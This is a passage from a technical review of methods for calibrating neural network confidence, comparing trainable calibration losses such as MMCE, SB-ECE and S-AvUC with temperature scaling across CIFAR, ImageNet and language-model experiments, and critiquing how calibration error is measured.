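The projection had lower ECE than a tuned weighted sum in five of six comparisons on clean and corrupted images, with accuracy within about 0.6 points. The exception was clean CIFAR-100, where ECE was 2.84% with the projection and 2.35% with the weighted sum. On iWildCam, which has photographs from wildlife cameras in new locations, ECE was 2.62% with the projection and 11.17% with the weighted sum, but filtering alone gave 2.57%.

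On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, a 121-layer DenseNet had an ECE of 9.0% with the full method and 17.2% with cross-entropy and temperature scaling. AugMix, which trains on randomly distorted images, reached 8.5% after temperature scaling and was more accurate (82.5% against 75.1%). But it did badly on real changes of setting, such as tissue slides from a new hospital.

### Language models trained on checkable answers

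In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the model keeps producing new responses, many of them wrong, so the training data contains plenty of mistakes. In the standard method, GRPO, the model writes several responses to a question, a program checks each answer, and training makes the better responses more likely. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that GRPO raised the mean confidence of Qwen3-8B, an open language model, from about 0.88 to above 0.98 on competition mathematics.

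They also proved that the accuracy and calibration gradients conflict under certain conditions. For one question, let R be 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one, and let φ be the confidence attached to a response. The model's accuracy, A, is the average of R over its responses, and its mean confidence, C, is the average of φ. Let ℓ(C, A) be a calibration loss, such as the squared gap between C and A. If the inner product takes into account how strongly each weight affects the response probabilities, the gradients of A and C have an inner product of Cov(R, φ). The direction that raises accuracy and the direction that improves calibration then have the inner product

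−(∂ℓ/∂C) × Cov(R, φ).

This is negative if the model is overconfident and tends to be more confident in its right responses than in its wrong ones. Lowering the mean confidence then means making confident responses rarer, and those are more often right.

The conflict depends on holding A fixed inside the calibration loss. Suppose that 40% of responses are right, with a confidence of 0.95, and the rest are wrong, with a confidence of 0.85. Mean confidence is 0.89, so the gap is 0.49. Moving one percentage point of probability from wrong responses to right ones raises accuracy by 0.01 but confidence by only 0.001, so the gap shrinks. If the derivative of the squared gap includes the change in A, the inner product becomes

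2(C − A) × (Var(R) − Cov(R, φ)),

which is never negative for an overconfident model, because φ lies between 0 and 1. The proof therefore applies to losses that treat correctness as a constant, as MMCE does. It also treats φ as fixed, although a confidence computed from response probabilities changes during training.

Ma and colleagues' remedy, DCPO, has the model write its answer and then state its confidence as a number. Correctness determines the reward for the words of the answer, and a separate reward applies only to the words that state the confidence. That second reward is minus the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target halfway between the response's correctness and the accuracy of its group of eight responses. An image classifier has no separate output for confidence, because its confidence is the class probability itself.

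The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks for Qwen3-8B.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, confidence from response probability | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| GRPO, stated confidence | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| GRPO with a separate confidence predictor | 60.4% | 0.271 |
| RLCR (Brier score added to a shared reward) | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO without separate rewards | 57.3% | 0.258 |

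Separating the rewards improved both accuracy and calibration. This is good evidence that a shared reward does harm, but not that accuracy and calibration trade off, since both were worse with the shared reward. RLCR's drop in accuracy also looks smaller when the baseline is GRPO with stated confidence, because asking the GRPO model to state its confidence already lowered its accuracy by three points.

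Ma and colleagues conclude that post-hoc calibration is insufficient, but they tested only a small network that predicts accuracy from token probabilities, and did not try temperature scaling.

The guarantee that DCPO's confidence matches its accuracy assumes a strictly proper scoring rule, but DCPO's reward uses absolute error, which is not strictly proper. If 70% of the responses to a question are right and the model cannot tell which, it gets the highest reward by stating a confidence of 0.85. Using only the group's accuracy as the target would lower the optimal confidence to about 0.7, but in the experiments this change raised ECE from 0.128 to 0.209.

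## How to measure whether a calibration loss has worked

The formula used for calibration error can change which training method ranks best. On the toy batch, ECE is 0.2 with five bins but 0.1 with one. For the network that Karandikar and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 with NLL alone, test ECE is 9.10% with squared gaps and equal-count bins, but 6.88% with absolute gaps and equal-width bins.

On CIFAR-10, the NLL and focal-loss networks have nearly the same error with squared gaps (5.59% and 5.45%), but with absolute gaps the focal-loss network has about twice the error of the NLL network (5.28% against 2.66%). Squaring makes no difference if every bin has the same gap, and it raises the result most if a few bins have large gaps. So the NLL network was probably close to calibrated on most images and badly calibrated on a minority, while the focal-loss network was underconfident by a similar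 amount on nearly all of them.

### Binning schemes and estimators

Equal-width bins divide the range of confidences into equal intervals. Equal-count bins, also called equal-mass bins, each hold the same number of predictions. On CIFAR, networks give most images a confidence near 1, so most predictions fall into the top equal-width bin and the lower bins hold too few for a reliable estimate of accuracy.

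*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* compared equal-width and equal-count bins on simulated predictions. The simulations used smooth curves fitted to the outputs of ten real networks, so the true calibration error was known exactly. Equal-count bins gave less biased estimates for all three binned estimators tested.

One of the three, the debiased estimator, subtracts from each squared gap the amount that sampling noise is expected to add. For a bin of nₘ predictions this is

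accₘ(1 − accₘ) / (nₘ − 1).

In the toy batch, the squared gap at 0.9 falls from 0.09 to 0.03, and the one at 0.7 falls from 0.01 to −0.03. The new values average 0, so ten predictions are too few to show that this network is miscalibrated.

The sweep estimator, which the same paper introduced, chooses the number of bins from the data. It tries one bin, then two equal-count bins, then three, and so on, and keeps the last number before accuracy falls from one bin to the next. With two bins, the toy batch has an accuracy of 0.8 in the lower bin and 0.6 in the upper one, so the estimator keeps a single bin and gives 0.1.

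The sweep estimator assumes that a network's accuracy never falls as its confidence rises. The paper defends this assumption for networks trained on likelihood, but notes that it may fail for networks trained on another criterion. It may therefore fail for networks trained with a calibration loss, which adds another criterion.

On the realistic simulations, the sweep estimator's average bias was about a third smaller than the debiased estimator's. The debiased estimator did better when the simulated network was perfectly calibrated. The choice of estimator also affected which post-hoc method looked best among temperature scaling, histogram binning (which replaces each confidence with the accuracy in its bin) and isotonic regression (which fits a rising step function). Ordinary ECE identified the best method for only 3 of the 10 networks, about as many as guessing would, while the sweep estimator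 identified it for 7.

Gupta, Rahimi and colleagues (2020), in *Calibration of Neural Networks using Splines*, measured calibration error without bins. Their KS error, named after the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for comparing two distributions, is the largest absolute value, over all thresholds α, of D(α), the running total of residuals on which ESD is built. On the toy batch it is 0.1. If a network is overconfident at every confidence, or underconfident at every confidence, D moves in only one direction and the KS error equals the true ECE. On CIFAR-10, Karandikar's group measured KS errors of 2.64% for NLL and 5.22% for focal loss. These are almost identical to the ECEs with absolute gaps, which suggests that each network erred mostly in one direction.

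### Differences that could be chance

Many published gains from calibration losses are below two percentage points. In a simulation with evenly spread confidences, *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* found that reliably detecting a true error of 2% took more than 10,000 predictions. With fewer than 500, only errors above 10% could be detected reliably. The CIFAR test sets have 10,000 images each. Confidences near 1 produce less noise than evenly spread ones, so real comparisons on CIFAR are probably somewhat more sensitive than the simulation suggests. Training more networks averages out the randomness of training, but it doesn't remove the noise from the limited test set, because every network is tested on the same images.

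*TypedBench* (2026), a benchmark for fast decision models, compares each ECE with the average ECE that a perfectly calibrated model would have with the same confidences. It estimates this average by drawing new outcomes 200 times as if every confidence were correct. The toy batch has an ECE of 0.2, and the average for a perfectly calibrated network is 0.146. The ratio is 1.4, which is within the range of up to about 1.5 that *TypedBench* treats as possible by chance.

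The number of bins matters most after temperature scaling, when the remaining errors are small. Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark Study on Calibration*, evaluated 117,702 trained image classifiers using 5 to 500 bins. After temperature scaling, ECE doubled at 100 bins and rose fivefold at 500, and the rankings at these two settings had almost nothing in common. They recommend reporting several bin counts.

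Their results also give some reassurance about ECE, which ranked unscaled networks in much the same order as the KS error, MMCE, NLL and the Brier score did. Only class-wise error with equal-count bins disagreed, correlating negatively with the other measures on a reduced version of ImageNet. However, these networks differed in architecture, not in training loss, and the measures could agree less on networks trained to lower one particular measure.

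A model with a low ECE can also be miscalibrated on individual classes. *Multiclass Calibration Assessment and Recalibration of Probability Predictions* (2026) applied temperature scaling to a CIFAR-10 network and got a reliability diagram close to the diagonal, with an ECE comparable to that of more complex methods, but a statistical test still rejected calibration, mainly because of the cat and dog classes. The lecture notes *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) favour tests of this general kind, which use running totals instead of bins. However, Lane points out that with a large enough sample, a test will reject calibration for any real classifier, so a p-value needs to be reported with an estimate of the size of the error.

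### Networks graded on what they trained for

If researchers train with SB-ECE and then use ECE both to choose its settings and to rank the results, a lower ECE is weak evidence that the probabilities have become more useful. Karandikar's group also checked their main CIFAR results with the sweep estimator and the KS error. On CIFAR-100, adding SB-ECE to focal loss lowered the KS error from 4.20% to 0.71%. This rules out an artefact of one binning scheme, but both checks still compare top-class confidence with accuracy, so a constant prediction at the base rate would also pass them.

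The usual remedy is to report NLL and the Brier score alongside ECE. Both are strictly proper, so a network cannot improve them by giving up information about its inputs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), drawing on an analysis by Ferrer and Ramos, recommends replacing ECE with the calibration part of a proper score. It also objects to ECE because a perfectly calibrated model may not minimise it. This is true when ECE is estimated from a finite sample, but with unlimited data such a model has an ECE of zero.

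NLL isn't a neutral measure either, because cross-entropy training minimises it directly and temperature scaling usually does so on held-out data. It also improves when accuracy does, so a lower NLL need not mean better calibration. Reporting NLL before and after temperature scaling helps separate the two effects. The drop measures how much miscalibration a single temperature could remove, and the remaining NLL mainly reflects how informative the network's outputs are.

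### Two rules for choosing the settings

Researchers must choose β and the other settings of a calibration loss before they can test it. Karandikar's group chose the settings with the lowest ECE among those within 1% of the best accuracy. Horowitz and Gal used the settings with the lowest validation NLL for every method.

The two rules can disagree even when accuracy is the same. Suppose that a two-class network is right on 90% of one half of its inputs and 70% of the other half. One setting of the loss gives slightly wrong confidences that still separate the halves, and another gives 0.8 to everything:

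| Quantity | Informative setting | Constant setting |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the 90% half | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Confidence on the 70% half | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| ECE | 3.5% | 0 |
| NLL | 0.472 | 0.500 |

Choosing by ECE leads to the constant setting, while NLL leads to the informative one. The limit on lost accuracy does not rule out the constant setting, because both settings get the same number of predictions right.

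Selection by ECE favours SB-ECE, S-AvUC and weighted MMCE, because their settings can shift confidence until it matches accuracy on average. It also favours methods with many settings, since a longer search is more likely to find a low ECE by luck. Selection by NLL favours cross-entropy and methods that raise accuracy. If a calibration loss makes the outputs less informative, selection by NLL tends to choose a small β, which may hide how far the loss could have lowered ECE. Horowitz and Gal acknowledge that their rule can select a setting with a higher ECE, and that it differs from the rule used in several of the original papers.

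If engineers plan to apply temperature scaling, validation NLL after scaling seems a better criterion than either, because it does not penalise a network for an error that the temperature will remove.

### Conditions for a fair comparison with post-hoc methods

Temperature scaling uses held-out data to fit one number, and training with a calibration loss uses it to choose settings. Both methods should get the same held-out examples, kept separate from the test set. If a method also trains the network on some of those examples, as interleaved training does, the baseline should be allowed to train on them too.

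Tuning effort is harder to equalise. Karandikar's group tuned only the penalty on large weights for the plain NLL network, but tuned that penalty and three other settings for S-AvUC. A fairer search would give each method the same number of training runs and use the baseline's runs to tune settings such as the learning rate and the length of training. The temperature search must also reach its minimum, which may not have happened in the experiments by Barfoot's and Kalampalikis's groups.

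Every network should then be scored before and after the same rescaling, as *A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification* (2026) shows. The audit compared cross-entropy with evidential deep learning, in which a network outputs a distribution over class probabilities, using three models for each and ten seeds. It fitted a separate temperature for every model and seed on data reserved for calibration.

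| Training objective | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.077 to 0.085 | 0.025 to 0.031 |
| Evidential | 0.051 to 0.060 | 0.039 to 0.044 |

The evidential models were better calibrated before temperature scaling and worse afterwards. On a second dataset, they had no advantage even before scaling. Such reversals may be common, since Tao and colleagues found almost no correlation between their networks' ECE rankings before and after temperature scaling. If a calibration loss gives better results only before temperature scaling, it may have done no more than temperature scaling would.

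Results should also cover several seeds and report accuracy, because a calibration loss may lower it, while temperature scaling leaves it unchanged. Research on post-hoc methods already does much of this. *Order-Preserving Calibration with Input-Dependent Monotone Logit Maps* (2026) fits every method on the same number of held-out examples (5,000 for CIFAR and 25,000 for ImageNet) and reports NLL and four kinds of calibration error, averaged over ten seeds.

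### Whether a lower ECE improves decisions

A lower ECE does not always lead to better decisions. In the example with two halves, suppose that acting on a right prediction gains 1 and acting on a wrong one loses 5. Acting then has a positive expected gain only if the chance of being right is above 5/6, or about 0.83. Someone who trusts the informative setting acts only on the 90% half and gains an average of 0.2 per case across both halves. The constant setting has an ECE of zero, but someone who trusts it never acts and so gains nothing.

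The informative setting is at least as good as the constant one for every choice of gain and loss. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) gives a similar example of a miscalibrated predictor that is at least as useful as a perfectly calibrated one for every decision problem.

Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, worked out when miscalibration does cost something. Let t be the probability above which acting pays, and let c be the true frequency behind an output p. If p and c are on the same side of t, the miscalibration costs nothing, because the decision is the same. If they are on opposite sides, the expected loss is

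(cost of acting wrongly + cost of failing to act) × |c − t|.

With the costs above, the sum in brackets is 6. An output of 0.88 with a true frequency of 0.80 would therefore lose 6 × 0.033 = 0.2 per case. An output of 0.70 with a true frequency of 0.62 would lose nothing, although ECE counts the two errors equally.

They tested this formula on hate-speech detection with six pretrained models, 14 datasets and 11 values of t. The formula predicted the benefit of isotonic regression well (r² = 0.88). ECE and three other calibration errors correlated very poorly with the benefit of any of the five recalibration methods.

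A second source of loss remains after perfect recalibration, because cases with the same output can have different true probabilities. This accounts for the constant setting's loss of 0.2 per case. In the experiments, isotonic regression improved decisions more than four other recalibration methods, some of them more elaborate, but fine-tuning the last layer brought still larger gains. Training methods may therefore be able to reduce this loss, which post-hoc scaling cannot do. However, SB-ECE and MMCE do not measure it, so a lower value of either does not show that training has reduced it.

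Theorists have tried to design calibration measures to support decisions. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) requires such a measure to be actionable and testable. An actionable measure guarantees that people lose little by trusting predictions with a small measured error, and a testable one can be estimated from a small sample. According to *Smoothed Elicitation Complexity for Approximate Γ-calibration of Discrete Classification Tasks* (2026), ECE is not testable because it needs bins, while the distance to the nearest calibrated model is testable but not actionable.

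A model can be a small distance from calibrated and still lead to wrong decisions, as a variant of the example from Błasiok and colleagues shows. If their model gave 0.51 to the input always labelled 0 and 0.49 to the one always labelled 1, it would be only 0.01 away from a calibrated model, but anyone who acted only when the prediction was above 0.5 would be wrong in every case.

*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) describes the calibration decision loss, which measures miscalibration by its effect on decisions. For a given task, the loss is the payoff someone loses by trusting the predictions as they are instead of correcting them first. The overall measure is the largest such loss over all tasks with bounded payoffs.

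When the costs in a particular application are known, researchers can report the actual cost of the decisions. *TypedBench* computes this cost for two policies, one that always follows the most probable class and one that uses the probabilities to choose the option with the lowest expected cost. The difference between the two costs measures the benefit of using the probabilities in that application.

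## First comparisons with temperature scaling

Temperature scaling was already the main baseline when Kumar and colleagues introduced MMCE in 2018. In their experiments, NLL training followed by temperature scaling usually gave a lower ECE than training with MMCE alone. In 2021, Karandikar and colleagues reported larger gains for SB-ECE and S-AvUC, but more than half of their best-known improvement came from changing the primary loss.

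### MMCE with and without a temperature

Kumar's group took networks from public code, kept their usual regularisation, and trained each one twice, once with NLL alone and once with NLL plus weighted MMCE. They then fitted a temperature to each version on validation sets of 699 to 5,000 examples. The table gives test ECE in per cent, computed with 20 bins. The two sets of film reviews are IMDB and SST.

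| Dataset and network | NLL | NLL, then TS | MMCE | MMCE, then TS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 4.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 4.6 | 1.21 | 1.1 | 1.19 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 4.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-32 | 19.6 | 2.5 | 6.9 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 15.0 | 2.5 | 8.9 | 2.3 |
| Bird species, Inception | 2.6 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 20 Newsgroups, CNN | 16.5 | 15.8 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
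| IMDB, attention network | 4.9 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| SST, tree LSTM | 7.4 | 1.8 | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| Phone sensors, LSTM | 7.6 | 3.8 | 5.9 | 3.7 |

MMCE lowered ECE in all ten settings, but temperature scaling of the plain network lowered it further in seven. The difference was largest on CIFAR-100, where the scaled networks had an ECE of 2.5% and the MMCE networks had 6.9% and 8.9%. MMCE did better than temperature scaling on 20 Newsgroups, on IMDB and, slightly, with ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10.

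MMCE combined with temperature scaling had the lowest average ECE, at 2.2%, compared with 3.3% for temperature scaling alone. Nearly all of that advantage comes from 20 Newsgroups. Over the other nine settings, the averages are 1.8% and 1.9%, respectively.

Kumar and colleagues attribute 70% of the combination's reduction in ECE to MMCE and 30% to temperature scaling, but this split depends on which method is counted first. Average ECE falls from 8.7% to 4.1% with MMCE, and then to 2.2% when temperature scaling is added, which gives roughly their figures. If temperature scaling is counted first, it lowers ECE from 8.7% to 3.3% and accounts for 84% of the total reduction.

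MMCE compares better with temperature scaling on proper scores than on ECE. In the nine settings for which the paper reports these scores, MMCE without temperature scaling had a lower Brier score than the temperature-scaled NLL network in seven and a lower NLL in six. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-32, for example, MMCE's ECE was almost three times that of the scaled network, but its Brier score was 0.445 against 0.467 and its NLL was 1.24 against 1.26.

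A likely reason is that MMCE training lowered the refinement error, which temperature scaling cannot do. Some of the gain probably comes from accuracy, which rose from 67.0% to 67.7% in that setting and rose in seven of the ten settings overall. However, most of the NLL differences are only 0.01 to 0.05, and the tables don't show the spread over repeated runs.

### The exception on 20 Newsgroups

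Temperature scaling only reduced ECE on 20 Newsgroups from 16.5% to 15.8%. Kumar and colleagues explain that it made an overconfident network underconfident. This is surprising because a temperature that minimises NLL should not leave a network underconfident throughout.

The two-class case shows why. Let m be the margin by which the predicted class's logit exceeds the other one. The derivative of the average NLL with respect to 1/T is then

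average of m × (r − a).

If the network is underconfident at every confidence level, this average is negative and lowering the temperature would reduce the NLL further, so the search has not reached the minimum. With 20 classes the formula is more complicated, so this argument is only approximate. Still, an underconfidence of about 16 points suggests that the search stopped at the wrong temperature or that the 900 validation documents were unrepresentative.

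Mukhoti and colleagues later used the same dataset, split and type of network, and the exception disappeared. Temperature scaling cut the plain network's ECE from 17.9% to 2.4% and the MMCE network's from 15.5% to 6.8%. They chose the temperature with the lowest validation ECE instead of the lowest NLL, but it did well on both measures, also halving the plain network's test NLL from 1.77 to 0.88.

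Even in the 2018 experiments, training with an entropy penalty gave better calibration on this dataset than MMCE, with an ECE of 2.3%. The entropy penalty does not depend on whether predictions are right.

### Predictions above 99% confidence

Kumar and colleagues also objected that temperature scaling lowers confidence indiscriminately. Some applications, such as medical screening, save human work only when the network is very confident. The researchers therefore counted the test predictions with confidence above 0.99 and required more than 99% of these to be right. The table gives the share of predictions above 0.99, with their accuracy in brackets. The last column, calculated from the others, is the accuracy of the predictions that temperature scaling moved below 0.99.

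| Dataset and network | NLL | NLL, then TS | MMCE | Moved below 0.99 by TS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 89% (97.7%) | 40% (99.6%) | 72% (99.7%) | 96% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 86% (98.0%) | 51% (99.7%) | 67% (99.7%) | 96% |
| IMDB | 48% (98.3%) | 12% (99.5%) | 19% (99.4%) | 98% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 61% (92.1%) | 0% | 45% (96.3%) | 92% |
| Bird species | 55% (98.7%) | 40% (99.3%) | 48% (99.3%) | 97% |

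With ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, MMCE gave 72% of predictions a confidence above 0.99, compared with 40% for temperature scaling, and both groups of high-confidence predictions met the required accuracy. MMCE produced more high-confidence predictions in every comparison, but on 20 Newsgroups their accuracy was almost three percentage points below the requirement.

The last column is evidence against the claim that temperature scaling removes legitimate confidence. With ResNet-110, it lowered the confidence from above 0.99 to below 0.99 on 49% of the test images, and the network classified only 96% of those images correctly. A confidence above 0.99 was therefore too high for these predictions as a group, and the same is true in the other four rows.

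MMCE's larger sets could still be a real advantage, but comparing them at a fixed threshold is a poor test. In a two-class problem, temperature scaling keeps predictions in the same order of confidence, so a user who wants to automate 72% of cases can lower the threshold. It would be more useful to compare the accuracy of each network's most confident 72% of predictions, but the paper does not report those figures.

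Mukhoti's group repeated the count of high-confidence predictions on CIFAR-10 and did not find the advantage for MMCE. Their ResNet-110 trained with MMCE gave 98% of predictions a confidence above 0.99, but only 96.7% of these were right. After temperature scaling, 10.6% of its predictions were above 0.99, compared with 11.5% for the plain network. The best temperature was 2.8 for both networks, so MMCE had done little to reduce overconfidence. With focal loss, 31% of predictions stayed above 0.99 after scaling, and 99.7% of those were right.

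### Forty-two combinations in 2021

Karandikar and colleagues ran a larger experiment with seven pairs of dataset and primary loss: NLL, focal loss and squared error on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and NLL alone on ImageNet. They trained each pair without a secondary loss and with each of five secondary losses (MMCE, SB-ECE, S-AvUC, AvUC and a gradient-stopped version of AvUC). They ran each of the 42 combinations ten times, using a 28-layer Wide ResNet for CIFAR and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet.

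The table gives the main results in per cent, using squared gaps and 15 equal-count bins. These errors are not comparable with those in the 2018 table, which uses absolute gaps.

| Training loss | CIFAR-100 | Then TS | CIFAR-10 | Then TS | ImageNet | Then TS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 9.10 | 5.36 | 5.59 | 1.95 | 3.81 | 2.17 |
| NLL + MMCE | 4.77 | 4.06 | 1.55 | 1.09 | 3.12 | 2.18 |
| NLL + SB-ECE | 6.86 | 3.18 | 5.84 | 2.28 | 3.11 | 1.92 |
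| NLL + S-AvUC | 6.10 | 9.13 | 5.87 | 2.24 | 2.26 | 2.02 |
| Focal | 4.66 | 6.47 | 5.45 | 2.69 | – | – |
| Focal + MMCE | 5.07 | 3.58 | 8.74 | 3.13 | – | – |
| Focal + SB-ECE | 2.30 | 5.16 | 1.19 | 2.08 | – | – |
| Focal + S-AvUC | 1.57 | 4.15 | 1.58 | 1.34 | – | – |

The paper's abstract reports an 82% reduction in ECE on CIFAR-100, while accuracy falls slightly, from 78.7% to 78.1%. ECE drops from 9.10% with NLL to 1.57% with focal loss plus S-AvUC, so the comparison changes both the primary and the secondary loss. Focal loss alone lowers ECE to 4.66%, which is 59% of the total improvement. Adding S-AvUC to NLL instead gives an ECE of 6.10%, higher than the 5.36% that temperature scaling gives without a calibration loss.

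On CIFAR-100, S-AvUC cut the calibration error of the focal-loss network by two thirds, to 1.57%, and no network in the experiment got that low after temperature scaling. The improvement is smaller when the error is measured over all classes, not only the predicted one. This class-wise error fell 28%, from 3.78% with NLL to 2.72% with focal loss plus S-AvUC.

On CIFAR-10, adding the soft losses to NLL did not help, even with interleaved training, while temperature scaling cut the plain network's ECE to 1.95%. Dirichlet calibration, a post-hoc method with many more parameters, did slightly worse, with an ECE of 2.45%.

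MMCE had the opposite pattern on CIFAR-10, cutting ECE to 1.55% when combined with NLL but raising it from 5.45% to 8.74% when combined with focal loss. This would be expected if the experiment used weighted MMCE, which lowers confidence. Lowering confidence improves the calibration of an overconfident NLL network but worsens that of an underconfident focal-loss network.

On ImageNet, a network trained with S-AvUC had an ECE of 2.26%, and one trained with plain NLL and then temperature-scaled had 2.17%. The standard errors are about 0.05 points each, so the two are practically equal. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE of the networks trained with SB-ECE and S-AvUC to 1.92% and 2.02%. Those values are at most a quarter of a point lower than with NLL and temperature scaling, and SB-ECE reduced accuracy by 1.1 points.

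Averages over all seven pairs are kinder to the calibration losses:

| Secondary loss | ECE | ECE after TS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| MMCE | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| SB-ECE | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| S-AvUC | 3.5 | 3.6 |

All three losses lowered average ECE before and after scaling, and MMCE, the oldest, had the lowest average after scaling. But these averages weight all primary losses equally, including some that nobody would choose to use with temperature scaling. The S-AvUC average also includes a CIFAR-10 network trained on squared error whose accuracy fell from 95.0% to 92.0%.

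Karandikar and colleagues rank the losses by Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation. S-AvUC ranks first, followed by MMCE and SB-ECE, and every effect is far above the usual threshold for "huge". But repeated runs of the same network vary little, so even a modest reduction in ECE can produce a huge d.

The 2021 paper, unlike the 2018 paper, reports no NLL or Brier scores, so readers cannot tell from it whether the better-calibrated networks gave more useful probabilities overall. The omission matters more because Karandikar's group chose the settings by ECE.

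### When a temperature makes calibration worse

Temperature scaling raised ECE in 20 of the 42 combinations, including 13 of the 18 on CIFAR-100. For focal loss plus S-AvUC, it raised ECE from 1.57% to 4.15%. A temperature of 1 leaves a network unchanged, so choosing the temperature with the lowest test ECE could never raise ECE.

Part of the problem is that temperature scaling minimises NLL. In the two-class formula above, each residual is multiplied by the margin m, so the most confident predictions have the most influence on the temperature. If they are overconfident and the rest are underconfident, the fit can improve calibration for the first group and worsen it for the second. Karandikar and colleagues found both overconfidence and underconfidence in networks trained on squared error, and temperature scaling raised ECE for most of those networks.

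One recommendation is to use a temperature only if it improves calibration on held-out data. With that rule, the baseline calibration error for a focal-loss network on CIFAR-100 would be 4.66%, not 6.47%.

### Fitting the temperature with SB-ECE

A calibration loss can also be used to choose the temperature. TS-SB-ECE trains the network as usual, then picks the temperature that minimises SB-ECE instead of NLL on held-out data. The table shows its effect on the seven networks trained without a secondary loss.

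| Dataset and primary loss | No scaling | TS | TS-SB-ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, NLL | 9.10 | 5.36 | 4.69 |
| CIFAR-100, focal loss | 4.66 | 6.47 | 4.84 |
| CIFAR-100, squared error | 4.17 | 5.22 | 4.79 |
| CIFAR-10, NLL | 5.59 | 1.95 | 1.16 |
| CIFAR-10, focal loss | 5.45 | 2.69 | 1.77 |
| CIFAR-10, squared error | 6.58 | 5.33 | 4.43 |
| ImageNet, NLL | 3.81 | 2.17 | 3.32 |

Karandikar and colleagues report that TS-SB-ECE did better than ordinary temperature scaling in 35 of the 42 combinations, although their full table shows 34. It did worse in four of the six ImageNet combinations, including the plain network, where its ECE was 3.32%, compared with 2.17% for ordinary temperature scaling. The reason is unclear. TS-SB-ECE also gave a higher ECE than the unscaled network in 11 combinations, about half as many as ordinary temperature scaling did.

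The CIFAR-10 result weakens the case for training with a calibration loss. A plain NLL network with TS-SB-ECE had an ECE of 1.16% and an accuracy of 95.5%. The best result without scaling, from focal loss plus SB-ECE, was an ECE of 1.19% with an accuracy of 95.1%. Using SB-ECE only to fit the temperature after training was therefore about as effective as including it in the training loss. On CIFAR-100, however, TS-SB-ECE left the plain network with an ECE of 4.69%, twice that of focal loss plus SB-ECE.

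Minimising a binned objective can also give the wrong temperature. On the toy batch, minimising SB-ECE with five bins and a softness of 0.01 gives a temperature of about 1.7, compared with 2.8 for NLL. The lower temperature changes the confidences of 0.9 and 0.7 to 0.78 and 0.62 and reduces SB-ECE from 0.19 to 0.06. But the first group is still overconfident by 0.18 and the second underconfident by 0.18. SB-ECE is low because most of the two groups' membership is now in the same bin, where their errors cancel. The average gap of the two groups is 0.18 at this temperature, slightly worse than the 0.16 at the NLL temperature.

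Earlier researchers had also chosen temperatures by calibration error. Kumar's group fitted them with MMCE and found that this reduced ECE about as much as fitting with NLL. Mukhoti and colleagues tried temperatures between 0 and 10 in steps of 0.1, kept the one with the lowest hard-binned ECE on validation data, and found that this gave stronger baselines than NLL did.

Temperature scaling fits only one number, so a search for it needs no gradient, and soft bins lose their main advantage over hard ones. Karandikar and colleagues describe a search with hard bins as promising, but expect it to be noisier and slower than a search with soft bins. The extra time should matter only when the network has a very large number of classes, as a language model does.

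Soft bins are still used for post-hoc calibration. *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025) replaces NLL with a loss computed over 15 soft bins, on the grounds that minimising NLL can conflict with calibration. It also smooths the absolute value of each bin's gap between confidence and accuracy near zero, so that the gradient shrinks gradually as the gap closes.

### Corrupted and unfamiliar images

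A temperature fitted on clean images may be wrong for blurred or noisy ones. Karandikar and colleagues therefore tested their CIFAR networks on images with many kinds of corruption at five strengths. Networks trained with a calibration loss or focal loss generally had a lower ECE than those trained with NLL alone, with or without temperature scaling.

The best methods on clean images were not the best on corrupted ones. Focal loss and MMCE had a higher ECE than the soft losses on clean images but a lower one under the strongest corruption. The paper does not recommend any single method.

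Low confidence on clean images could explain this reversal. If corruption lowers accuracy by 20 points but mean confidence by only 10, a network calibrated on clean images becomes overconfident by 10 points, while one that was underconfident by 5 points becomes overconfident by 5. Focal loss leaves networks underconfident on clean CIFAR images. If that underconfidence is the main reason for its lead, a plain NLL network with a temperature somewhat above the best one for clean images should do about as well, but the experiment did not include that comparison.

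TS-SB-ECE had a lower ECE than ordinary temperature scaling at every strength of corruption, for networks trained with each of the three primary losses. Its advantage was about the same at all strengths, so it seems to come from a better temperature in general rather than from robustness to corruption.

Karandikar's group tested ImageNet models on corrupted images, a newly collected test set, and drawings, sculptures and other renditions of the same classes. S-AvUC had the lowest ECE on all three, but the differences were small compared with the remaining error. On the renditions, ECE was between 22% and 24% for NLL alone and for NLL with each of the three calibration losses.

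Karandikar and colleagues conclude that training for calibration has a "fundamental advantage" over training with NLL and then applying post-hoc scaling. Their results on corrupted CIFAR images support this conclusion for ordinary temperature scaling, but their ImageNet results cannot support it because that comparison includes no temperature-scaled network.

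## What later comparisons found

In the broadest comparison since 2021, calibration losses rarely improved on temperature scaling. Horowitz and Gal trained networks with MMCE, MDCA, S-AvUC and five other objectives on eleven combinations of dataset and network, and scored each one before and after temperature scaling. They were proposing a rival method, NeSCal, so their ranking of it calls for some caution, but they had less reason to favour plain cross-entropy over the three calibration losses. They did not test SB-ECE.

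### Eight objectives in eleven settings

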